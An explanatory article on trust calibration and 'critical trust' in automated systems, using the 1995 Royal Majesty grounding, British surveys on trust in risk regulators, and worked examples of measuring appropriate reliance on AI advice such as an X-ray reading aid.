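# Critical trust and trust calibration: when operators' reliance follows the perceived limits of automated systems

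## Trust, reliance and the limits of automated systems

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began studying it in the 1980s, focusing on industrial plants and aircraft. The research now also covers software that reads medical scans, answers questions or writes code. In each setting, an operator uses or supervises the system and can accept, check or override what it does. Few operators can check everything, so they rely on the system where they believe it works and step in where they believe it fails, though these beliefs may be wrong. A related idea, critical trust, means relying on something while staying sceptical of it. The term comes from research on how the public regards risk regulators.

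### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At 22:25 on 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The sea was calm and visibility was at least 10 miles. The officers thought they were in the shipping lane, about 17 miles further east. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

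According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began at 12:52 on 9 June, less than an hour after the ship left port, when the antenna cable of its GPS receiver pulled away from its connection. The signal came back briefly and then was lost for good. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position by starting from the last known position and adding the distance and direction measured by the speed log and gyrocompass. This method did not correct for wind or current. The wind blew steadily from the east-north-east, strongly enough to set up a current that would carry the ship about 8 miles off in a day, and it also pushed on the ship's high sides.

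The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second in total, then showing the letters DR (dead reckoning) and SOL (no valid satellite solution) in much smaller characters than the rest of the readout. The display measured about 3 inches by 3.5 and sat in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. The receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer never connected it. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot therefore treated the dead-reckoning estimates as satellite positions, and the map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned track.

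Accounts differ on how long this lasted. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives 24 hours and cites the NTSB, but the NTSB wrote "more than 34 hours". By the NTSB's clock times, about 33 and a half hours passed between the first loss of signal and the grounding. "More than 34 hours" fits better if the count starts at the ship's noon departure.

Four experienced officers, including the master, missed the GPS failure for so long because it did not resemble the failures they had seen before. In those, which they called "chopping", something blocked or disturbed the signal for a few minutes, the map on the radar screen jumped about, and an alarm on the autopilot usually sounded. The officers had learned to expect a jumping map and a loud alarm whenever GPS data was bad. But the alarm sounded only when the receiver's position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned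 position. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm could not sound however far the ship drifted.

### From actual limit to outcome

The case breaks down into five links, which are worth keeping apart because each can fail separately.

| Link | Meaning | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Actual limit | A condition under which the system performs badly or does not do what the operator wants | Without satellites, the position error grows with wind and current |
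| Perceived limit | What the operator believes about when the system fails, true or not | GPS is unreliable when the map jumps and the alarm sounds |
| Trust | The operator's attitude that the system will help | The officers held GPS to be better than their other instruments |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output, or leaving a task to it | The autopilot steered by GPS, and the officers plotted hourly positions from GPS |
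| Outcome | What happens as a result | The ship ran aground 17 miles from its supposed position |

The officers' reliance closely followed the limit they perceived. When chopping occurred, they sensibly took the autopilot off GPS steering until the signal recovered. On this voyage the map never jumped, so they kept relying on GPS. Their understanding of how the system could fail was incomplete, and a general instruction to trust GPS less would have been too broad a remedy. They needed either to know that the receiver could fail without an obvious sign or to have a device that made the failure obvious. The NTSB concluded that a connected external alarm would have alerted them shortly after they left Bermuda.

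Even the officers' checks assumed that the GPS was right. The master required a position on the paper chart every hour, but the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the screen. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land, but the second officer used it only as a backup in case GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found their positions about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the buoy he passed at 19:20, which probably marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the shipping lane. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

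The last few hours fit the five links less neatly. The chief officer mistook that buoy for the one at the lane entrance because it appeared on radar when and where he expected. The next buoy never appeared, but the second officer told the master that he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the lane, and then blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer acted on none of this. The depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was at its harbour setting of zero. A false belief about GPS explains the first day well enough. By the evening, however, clear evidence contradicted the screen, and researchers call following a system despite such evidence automation bias. Any account of what the officers believed also involves some guesswork, since the NTSB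 worked from testimony given after the accident and wrote that the crew "probably" saw no need to suspect the GPS.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, argued for distinguishing trust in a machine from reliance on it, although everyday speech treats them as much the same. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is a behaviour, so an observer can see whether an officer leaves the autopilot engaged or takes the wheel.

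Earlier writers defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, or the state of being at risk. The second definition, from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, was the most widely used at the time. Lee and See organise these definitions with a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In this framework, a perceived limit is a belief, and trust is the attitude that links such beliefs to the intention to rely.

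Separating trust from reliance is useful because other factors can intervene at every step between them. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. Setting it up may take more effort than it saves. Operators who have little trust in a system and a good deal of confidence in themselves tend to take manual control. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own performance and did exactly as well. If a researcher defines trust as use, the effects of time pressure, workload and overconfidence are all counted as trust, and a designer who wants to change behaviour will not know which of them to work on.

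In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Misuse, of which the Royal Majesty is an example, can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often cause them by overlooking how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 2 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks there will be 1 true alarm and about 20 false ones. An operator who comes to ignore the alarm will be right about 20 times out of 21, but will miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse"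 for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how it affects the people left in charge. The unconnected alarm on the Royal Majesty is arguably an example.

### How closely trust fits the system

The outcome of reliance depends partly on how well trust matches the system's capability, and Lee and See describe this match in three ways.

Calibration is the overall match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Suppose a program reads X-rays and is right nine times in ten. A radiologist who expects that accuracy is well calibrated, one who expects perfection overtrusts the program, and one who expects it to be right only half the time distrusts it.

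Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability. Suppose a program is right on 95 per cent of sharp images and 60 per cent of blurred ones. If a radiologist's confidence in it falls only from 85 to 80 per cent when the image is blurred, resolution is poor, because a large drop in accuracy has produced only a small drop in trust.

Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver who trusts a car's cruise control to hold its speed, but not its steering assistance to follow a faded lane marking, has trust with high functional specificity. If that driver also trusts the steering less in heavy rain and more once the road dries, the trust has high temporal specificity.

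A good average can hide a bad fit at the moment that counts. Imagine a GPS receiver that gives sound positions in 99 hours out of 100, and an officer who expects exactly that. The officer's trust is perfectly calibrated over the year, and in the hundredth hour it is of no help. Something like this may have happened on the Royal Majesty. The NTSB thought that years of accurate GPS may have persuaded the officers that the old practice of using two independent sources was no longer necessary. (Researchers have several numerical measures of fit, and the choice between an average and a case-by-case measure changes their results.)

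Trust also moves with experience, and it moves with a lag. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how operators' trust changes after a fault. In its simplest form such an equation reads

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is the operator's trust, C is the level that the system's present performance would justify, and τ is a time constant. The larger the gap between trust and performance, the faster trust moves, so most of the adjustment comes early. After a time τ, about 37 per cent of the gap remains, and after 2τ about 14 per cent. A short τ means high temporal specificity. In experiments that Lee ran with Neville Moray, in which people controlled a simulated plant, a time-series model of this kind accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variation in reliance.

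The equation assumes that the operator can see how the system is performing, which often requires using it. An operator can watch a display that highlights possible targets without acting on it, but can only learn how an automatic pump controller behaves by letting it run the pump. Lee and See therefore draw trust and reliance as a loop. People who distrust a controller switch it off, so they learn nothing more about it and go on distrusting it, even if somebody has since repaired it. People who trust it watch it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust may end up with one leaving everything to the machine and the other doing everything by hand.

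### What trust rests on

An operator's trust can draw on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its reliability so far. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it within the range they intended.

The officers of the Royal Majesty knew a great deal about how well GPS performed, having used it for years, but rather little about how their receiver worked or what it was designed for. They knew what the letters DR and SOL meant, but the NTSB found that most of them did not properly understand the receiver's dead-reckoning mode and that they were probably unaware of what the alarm could not detect. The manufacturer had designed the receiver in the 1980s as a stand-alone instrument, when the satellite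 network was incomplete and navigators routinely used dead reckoning. Falling back on an estimate was reasonable when a navigator was looking at the receiver, but it became dangerous when an autopilot steered by the receiver's output as if it were always accurate.

People can use each kind of information to make guesses about the others. Someone who understands how a system works can predict its behavior in untested conditions, which they could not do from a record of past performance alone. Lee and See therefore advise designers to show operators how a system reaches its results and how its past performance varied with the situation. They also want designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if operators can judge it more accurately, but they leave this as a question for research.

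Bonnie Muir, who introduced the idea of calibrated trust to automation in 1987, expected trust in machines to grow as it does between people, from predictable behaviour to a sense of dependability and finally to something like faith. Her later experiments with Moray showed the reverse order. Operators who had read a description of the system's purpose began with faith and only later judged its dependability and predictability. Lee and See conclude that trust follows no fixed sequence and forms around whatever information people get first. A brochure or product name can therefore shape trust before the system has done any work.

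### From control rooms to AI decision aids

Muir's work followed "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator must mostly watch for rare failures, which people do poorly, and take over in emergencies with skills that have faded from lack of practice. The maker of the Royal Majesty's autopilot recognized this problem and warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system". Most of the terms the field still uses come from two later reviews, by Parasuraman and Riley in 1997 and by Lee and See in 2004.

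Researchers have since applied those terms to AI decision aids, which recommend a diagnosis, a loan decision or a line of code, and more recently to language models and to agents that carry out many steps before a person sees the result. The five links still apply, but the first has become harder to determine. An engineer at the GPS receiver's manufacturer could have said exactly when it would switch to dead reckoning, but the developers of a system trained on examples generally have to discover its limits through testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try. At best, then, the operator's understanding of those limits matches the developers' own.

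## Critical trust: relying on a system while doubting it

The officers of the Royal Majesty had stopped regularly comparing two independent sources of position. That habit allows a navigator to steer by an instrument without believing everything it shows. This mixture of reliance and doubt is called critical trust, a term that comes from research on risk regulators done in Britain in the early 2000s.

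### What people thought of a safety regulator

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, paid for a study of how much the public trusted it. As HSE explains in *Perceptions of and trust in the Health and Safety Executive*, the researchers began with open-ended discussions and used them to design a survey of a larger sample. The trade magazine EHS Today, in *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003), reported that trust in the HSE appeared high compared with trust in other regulators, although people knew little about what it did. They had some idea that it inspected workplaces and investigated accidents. They trusted it mainly for its independence and its concern for workers. In Lee and See's terms, this trust was based more on purpose than on performance.

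In *Critical trust*, Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues (2004) used survey data and 30 focus groups from this research to compare the HSE with the Railways Inspectorate, a related body that participants saw as quite separate and judged very differently. The researchers concluded that a choice between trusting and not trusting did not adequately describe what people said, which was often ambiguous and sometimes contradictory. Participants with little direct knowledge of a regulator formed a view from what they thought its job was, how it was organised and what kind of risk it dealt with.

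The remarks the researchers classed as critical trust included complaints that the regulator was petty, too slow to act and short of money. Asked at the end what the HSE should do more of, participants put extra resources for it first. People who simply distrusted the regulator would be unlikely to want it to have more resources.

### Two dimensions in the survey answers

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, found a similar mixture in attitudes to the government's handling of five risks: genetic testing, mobile phone radiation, climate change, genetically modified (GM) food and radioactive waste. They used principal-component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences between people's answers. The same two scores emerged for each risk. One was general trust, which covered competence, care,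 fairness and openness. The other was scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies.

In *Social Divisions of Trust* (2006), the social policy researcher Peter Taylor-Gooby reports results from the 2002 survey that Poortinga and Pidgeon directed. The survey presented thirteen statements about the government to a national random sample of 1,536 people. General trust accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the standardised responses, and scepticism for 16 per cent.

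A statement's loading on a component is roughly its correlation with that component. The statement that the government was competent enough to deal with the risk loaded 0.80 on general trust and −0.03 on scepticism, while the statement that it "distorts facts in its favour" loaded 0.00 on general trust and 0.84 on scepticism. People's views of the government's competence were therefore almost unrelated to their views of its honesty with the facts.

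Question wording may explain part of this. The three statements that made up the scepticism component were also the three that criticised the government, and critical statements often cluster in questionnaires because of their wording. But wording can't fully explain the component, because in a 2003 follow-up survey of 1,363 people, on GM food alone, the fairly neutral statement that the government wanted to promote GM food loaded with the scepticism items, at 0.62. The two components overlapped more in this survey, with every trust and scepticism item loading negatively on the other component, from −0.12 to −0.32. These loadings suggest a less sharp distinction than in 2002, although Taylor-Gooby calls it "if anything sharper".

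Poortinga and Pidgeon used the two dimensions to build a typology that ranges from full trust to "a deep type of distrust". Full trust is high trust with little scepticism, and deep distrust is the reverse. Critical trust combines high trust with high scepticism. They argued that in many situations a functioning society may be better served by critical but involved citizens. Their respondents mostly did not yet show critical trust, since average ratings of general trust fell below the midpoint of the scale for all five risks. Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007), in *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions*, later worked towards a conceptual model of critical trust.

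### The typology applied to an operator

The same two dimensions can describe how a ship's officer views a GPS receiver. Trust here means expecting the receiver to help, and scepticism means expecting that it could mislead.

| | Low scepticism | High scepticism |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Steers by GPS and copies chart positions from it | Steers by GPS and compares it every hour with a second source |
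| Low trust | Navigates by other means and gives the GPS little thought | Disconnects the GPS from the autopilot for fear of a false position |

Critical trust is the top right cell. The master of the Royal Majesty may have believed that the hourly chart positions put his ship in that cell, but the positions came from the GPS, so the ship belonged in the top left. An hourly routine looks the same in both cells, but only in the top right could the check give a different result from the system.

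### How critical trust differs from calibrated trust

Judging whether trust is calibrated requires knowing how well the system performs. An operator can adopt critical trust without that knowledge, by continuing to check the system for as long as its capability is uncertain.

Establishing that a system is reliable by checking its outputs can take a long time. Suppose an operator has checked n outputs and found no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a p of roughly 3/n, the highest error rate that is still reasonably plausible. After 100 faultless outputs, the system could still be wrong 3 per cent of the time, and after 1,000, 0.3 per cent.

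Suppose that a check takes one minute and an unnoticed error takes fifty minutes to fix. Checking then saves time if more than 2 per cent of outputs are wrong. An operator who has seen 100 faultless outputs cannot rule out an error rate that high and has good reason to keep checking. After 1,000 faultless outputs that reason has mostly gone, and checking every output would waste the time that the system was supposed to save.

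Calibrating trust from a system's record assumes that future outputs will be like past ones. The officers of the Royal Majesty learned from years of good positions how GPS behaved with a working antenna, but not how it behaved without one. Software makers can also change a system overnight with an update. An operator who stops checking because the record is good will not find out when the record no longer applies, so some checking remains useful even when trust is well calibrated. How much depends on how serious an error would be and how likely conditions are to change.

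### Distrust as a separate dimension

In research on organisations, Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies also argued in 1998 that trust and distrust are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one, so both can be high at once. Trust comes from expecting someone to act beneficially, and distrust from expecting them to act harmfully. A person who expects both will pursue the opportunities in a relationship while continually monitoring its risks.

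Peters and Visser (2023) point out in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that reducing an over-reliant operator's trust reduces reliance on right and wrong outputs alike. Imagine a program that gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and an operator who accepts them all. If a general warning makes the operator reject one answer in five at random, the operator will, on average, avoid 2 errors and lose 18 good answers. The operator needs a way to pick out the ten wrong answers. Peters and Visser associate that ability with distrust, which shows in wariness and monitoring.

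A defender of calibrated trust could reply that critical trust is just trust with high resolution, which falls when the system is likely to be wrong. That seems correct as a description of the desired result, but the two accounts differ on how to achieve it. If distrust is a separate attitude, a designer might get operators to monitor a system more closely without making them use it less, and a questionnaire that measured only trust would not detect the change. Peters and Visser suggest that trust might even rise, because operators who can verify an output have better grounds for accepting it.

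The usual way of scoring trust questionnaires can hide critical trust. The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has 12 items, five of which measure distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and average all 12. On a seven-point scale, an operator who answers 4 to every item scores 4.0, and one who answers 6 to every item, agreeing with the statements of both trust and distrust, scores 4.3. The first may have no opinion and the second may be practising critical trust, but their scores are nearly the same. When Randall Spain and colleagues tested the checklist, their factor analysis supported two related dimensions, trust and distrust, rather than one.

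The idea deserves stronger evidence than it has. The wording problem also applies to this questionnaire, which measures doubt with a separate set of statements. Peters and Visser cite studies of online banking and shopping in which trust and distrust were distinct, but note that the banking study found the same causes and consequences for both, which leaves little reason to separate them. They also report a criticism from organisational psychology that work on the two-dimensional view has mostly repeated common sense.

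### When distrust is healthy

Experiments in psychology have found some benefits in distrust. In work by Yaacov Schul and colleagues, distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations where routine strategies failed. Other studies found gains in creativity and memory. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) doubt that these results carry over easily to AI. Psychologists have mostly tied distrust to detecting dishonesty or bad intentions in other people, whereas the reasons to distrust an AI system usually don't involve bad intentions. Distrust can also do harm, because it makes people less willing to believe true information as well as false.

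Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" for a partly reasoned, partly emotional stance that is careful or negative towards a particular way of using AI. They imagine a health insurer that uses a scoring system to predict customers' future illnesses and sets premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, customers have reason to distrust its use because the insurer profits if the scores are too high. Healthy distrust differs from critical trust, in which an operator uses the system and checks it. The customer has no output to accept or override, and may reasonably want the insurer to stop using the system altogether.

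In their account, a person who distrusts one thing also has to trust something else. A doctor can doubt an AI diagnosis by trusting experience of similar cases, and a computer scientist with no medical knowledge might doubt the same diagnosis after noticing a flaw in the image. Taylor-Gooby recounts a similar case from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after the Chernobyl disaster. Government scientists made wrong predictions about the radiation, which caused the farmers heavy losses. They also made elementary mistakes in their experiments because they did not understand the local land or how sheep behaved. The farmers understood both, so they could see where the scientists went wrong.

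Telling operators to be more sceptical does little good if they have nothing to check the system's answers against. People often turn to an AI system because they lack the knowledge to judge its answers themselves. A second source or a colleague who knows the subject may help them more than added scepticism.

Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that healthy distrust could delay useful systems, and ask how long an institution should wait for people to overcome it. They argue that past discrimination, surveillance and data theft justify the delay for many current uses of AI. This argument is more convincing for the insurer's scoring system than for a tool that finds errors in spreadsheets. It is also conceptual, and they leave it to later research to measure healthy distrust and its effects on behaviour.

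### From regulators to machines

Critical trust is not an established term in automation research. Peters and Visser list it with "trust but verify" and "healthy distrust" as a phrase from work on the two-dimensional view, and found that technology researchers had given that view little attention. Applying the term to machines means borrowing it from the study of institutions, which differ from machines in important ways.

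Unlike a GPS receiver, a regulator has motives and answers to the public. Two of the three statements used to measure scepticism in 2002 were about motives: that the government distorts facts in its favour and that industry influences it too much. These make sense for the company that sells the receiver, but not for the receiver itself. The third statement, that the government changes its policies without good reason, is more like a complaint that software behaves differently after an unexplained update.

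A machine's failures are also easier to count than a regulator's. An engineer can run a program on thousands of cases with known answers, but nobody can replay a decade of railway regulation to see whether a different inspectorate would have prevented more accidents. Where such counts exist and cover the conditions of use, calibrated trust is the more useful goal, because an operator whose trust is calibrated knows how much to rely on the system. The advantage shrinks with general-purpose systems such as language models. Paaßen and colleagues note that people use these far beyond the purpose they were trained for, so a test result may be a poor guide to performance on the task at hand. The operator then has a general impression and little direct evidence, much like a member of the public judging the HSE.

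Operators may care about a machine's motives even when it has none. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that trust in AI includes both performance trust, which concerns whether a system works reliably, and moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. Some philosophers reject the idea of trusting AI because they think trust requires a being with good will or a sense of obligation. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as if they had such qualities, whether or not they do. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

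The balance between the two kinds of trust depends on the system. Another preprint, covering 20 AI systems, found that performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. Sincerity has become more relevant with chatbots, whose false statements have given them a reputation for lying. A user who thinks of these errors as lies may look for signs of bad faith, but it would be more useful to know which kinds of question the system tends to get wrong. Everett and colleagues also warn that treating AI as a trustworthy agent can shift responsibility away from its developers. It seems sensible for operators to ask separately how often the system is wrong and who gains if people rely on it.

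### Doubt without a choice

Reliance and doubt can also go together for a less admirable reason, which is that people have no alternative. Taylor-Gooby compared how trust and scepticism were related in different groups in the 2003 survey on GM food. Among respondents with a degree the correlation was −0.26, so those who were more sceptical trusted less. It was also −0.26 in the two highest social classes. In the two lowest classes it was +0.13, and among people whose qualifications stopped at GCSE level, the school examinations for 16-year-olds, it was +0.45. More scepticism went with more trust. (Taylor-Gooby's text describes the positive relation as the weaker one, which is true for class but not for education.)

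He explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, voice and loyalty. People who feel able to challenge the government want an answer to their doubts before they trust it. Others have the same doubts but don't expect anyone to listen, so they keep trusting it because they see little else to do. Discussion groups on science policy offered some support for this explanation. One participant said, "We have nothing but blind faith in what they present to us".

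These correlations need cautious interpretation. Analysts often construct the two scores so that they are uncorrelated across the whole sample. If that happened here, a negative correlation among graduates had to be roughly balanced by a positive one elsewhere, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the fact that one correlation is positive. Some survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and this is more common among people with less schooling. Agreeing with both the trusting and the sceptical statements would produce a positive correlation without any loyalty or resignation.

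Taylor-Gooby's explanation is still worth testing on operators, many of whom do not choose their systems. Paaßen and colleagues observe that workplace rules can require people to follow results they distrust. A clerk who doubts a fraud-detection program but must act on its alerts combines reliance with scepticism, which would meet the bare definition of critical trust. But the clerk's scepticism can help catch the program's errors only if the clerk has the time and authority to question an alert.

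Even when people can choose freely, their doubts may not affect their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. An operator who expresses doubt about a system on a questionnaire may still follow it at work. To find out which operators practise critical trust, a researcher would have to record what they check and what they do when a check fails.

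## Measuring whether reliance matches a system's limits

Imagine an aid that reads X-rays. Of the cases it meets, 80 per cent are familiar, meaning that they resemble the images its developers trained it on, and it reads 97 per cent of those correctly. In the other 20 per cent, the unfamiliar cases, it is right only 62 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.776 + 0.124 = 0.90.

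The radiologist who uses it is right in 80 per cent of both kinds of case when working alone. If the radiologist always accepts the aid's reading, 90 per cent of the final readings are correct. If the radiologist accepts it only in familiar cases and decides alone in the rest, the proportion correct is 0.776 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.936, or 93.6 per cent.

Suppose the radiologist trusts the aid at 90 per cent in every case. This trust is perfectly calibrated on average. Because 90 per cent is higher than the radiologist's own accuracy of 80 per cent, the sensible response is to accept every reading. Accuracy is then 3.6 percentage points below 93.6 per cent, a difference of 36 patients in every 1,000. The radiologist's trust lacks resolution, and no single level of trust applied to all cases reaches 93.6 per cent. At 85 per cent trust the radiologist would still accept every reading, and below 80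 per cent would ignore the aid and be right 80 per cent of the time.

### When a check is worth its cost

Operators often have a third option besides accepting an output and doing the work themselves, which is to check it. Whether that pays depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, c the cost of a check, and d the share of errors that a check catches. Without a check, the expected cost is pL. With one, the operator pays c and still suffers the errors that slip through, so the expected cost is c + (1 − d)pL. Checking is cheaper when

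p > c / (dL).

If an uncaught error wastes 20 minutes and a one-minute check catches every error, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. If the check catches only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. The earlier example of a one-minute check and a fifty-minute error applies the same rule with d equal to 1.

The X-ray aid is wrong in 3 per cent of familiar cases, below the 5 per cent threshold for checking, and in 38 per cent of unfamiliar cases, far above it. If each check counts as a loss of 1 and each missed error as a loss of 20, checking none of 1,000 cases gives a total loss of 2,000, because 100 errors get through. Checking all of them gives 1,000. Checking only the 200 unfamiliar cases gives 680, made up of 200 for the checks and 480 for the 24 errors missed in familiar cases. A radiologist who sees a 10 per cent risk in every case will check everything, and the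 loss will be 320 higher than necessary. Poor resolution leads to too much checking here, whereas it led to too much reliance when the choice was between accepting the aid's answer and deciding alone.

The share of errors a check catches matters as much as the effort it takes. If it catches one error in ten, the threshold rises to 50 per cent and even the unfamiliar cases aren't worth checking. The hourly chart positions on the Royal Majesty came from the GPS receiver, so for GPS errors d was close to zero, and no error rate could have justified the effort. The rule also assumes that a check never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If the radiologist checks by rereading the image and adopting the second reading, errors fall from 38 to 20 per cent in unfamiliar cases but rise from 3 to 20 per cent in familiar ones.

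### What questionnaires capture

The oldest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. Researchers can then compare the ratings with the system's performance. The testbed in *CRiDiT* (2026) makes this comparison while people are using a system. It subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust, and labels the person as over-trusting or under-trusting when the gap exceeds a chosen threshold. Either label triggers a warning to the user and a prompt to the language model.

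Whether trust counts as calibrated depends on which measure of the system's accuracy it is compared with. With a threshold of 10 points, the radiologist who trusts the aid at 90 per cent is well calibrated to its overall accuracy. For individual cases, that trust is 7 points below the aid's accuracy on a familiar image, which is within the threshold, but 28 points above its accuracy on an unfamiliar one, which is clear over-trust.

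Ratings also predict behaviour only weakly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system, as scored by questionnaire, and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in following. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, so a low score may come from a careful user as well as from one who dismisses the system.

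Bauhs and Cooke found this gap in a 1994 study. Information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024).

Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to put trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. In their game, a player hands any share of a sorting task to a robot called Otto, which sorts 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its pieces in time, depending on the round. The game pauses every 20 pieces so that the player can report how much they trust Otto. The paper describes the design and has no results yet, but recording how much work people hand over has a clear advantage over asking them, because it measures behaviour on a continuous scale.

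How much work to hand over depends on how the system compares with the operator in each kind of case, so it cannot be determined from the system's average accuracy alone. Reliance can therefore be inappropriate even when its share equals the system's capability. Suppose the radiologist, whose own accuracy is 80 per cent, accepts the X-ray aid's reading in a random 90 per cent of cases, to match its 90 per cent accuracy. The resulting accuracy is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 89 per cent, which is worse than always accepting the aid's reading.

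### Agreement, switching and the two ratios

Most experiments on AI advice now use a set-up from research on human advisers. The participant answers first, sees the advice, and may then change the answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures based on this set-up. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the system's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

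None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. To see how much that matters, suppose the X-ray question has a yes-or-no answer and, within each kind of case, the radiologist's errors are independent of the aid's. The first readings of 1,000 cases then divide as follows.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right at first | 720 | 80 |
| Radiologist wrong at first | 180 | 20 |

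The two disagree in 260 cases, and only there can the advice change a decision for better or worse. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two ratios on those cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 180 cases in which the radiologist, wrong at first, switches to the aid's right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of the 80 cases in which the radiologist, right at first, keeps that answer against the aid's wrong one. Three ways of using the aid compare like this:

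| | Always follows the aid | Follows it in familiar cases only | Follows it as often as that, but at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Switch fraction | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Relative AI reliance | 180 of 180 (100%) | 155 of 180 (86%) | 121 of 180 (67%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 of 80 (0%) | 61 of 80 (76%) | 26 of 80 (33%) |
| Final accuracy | 90.0% | 93.6% | 86.7% |

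Agreement and switching are identical in the last two columns, although one radiologist gets 69 more patients right than the other. The two ratios differ, however. Anyone who follows advice without regard to the case will have ratios that add up to 100 per cent, however often they follow it, so a sum above 100 per cent shows an ability to tell good advice from bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this two-dimensional measure, along with studies that instead add the two kinds of success or error, or take their ratio.

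In an experiment with 200 participants, Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios to study explanations of AI advice. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. A single score can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7 per cent) and without them (40.0 per cent), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the overall score, even if they have learned nothing about the system's limits.

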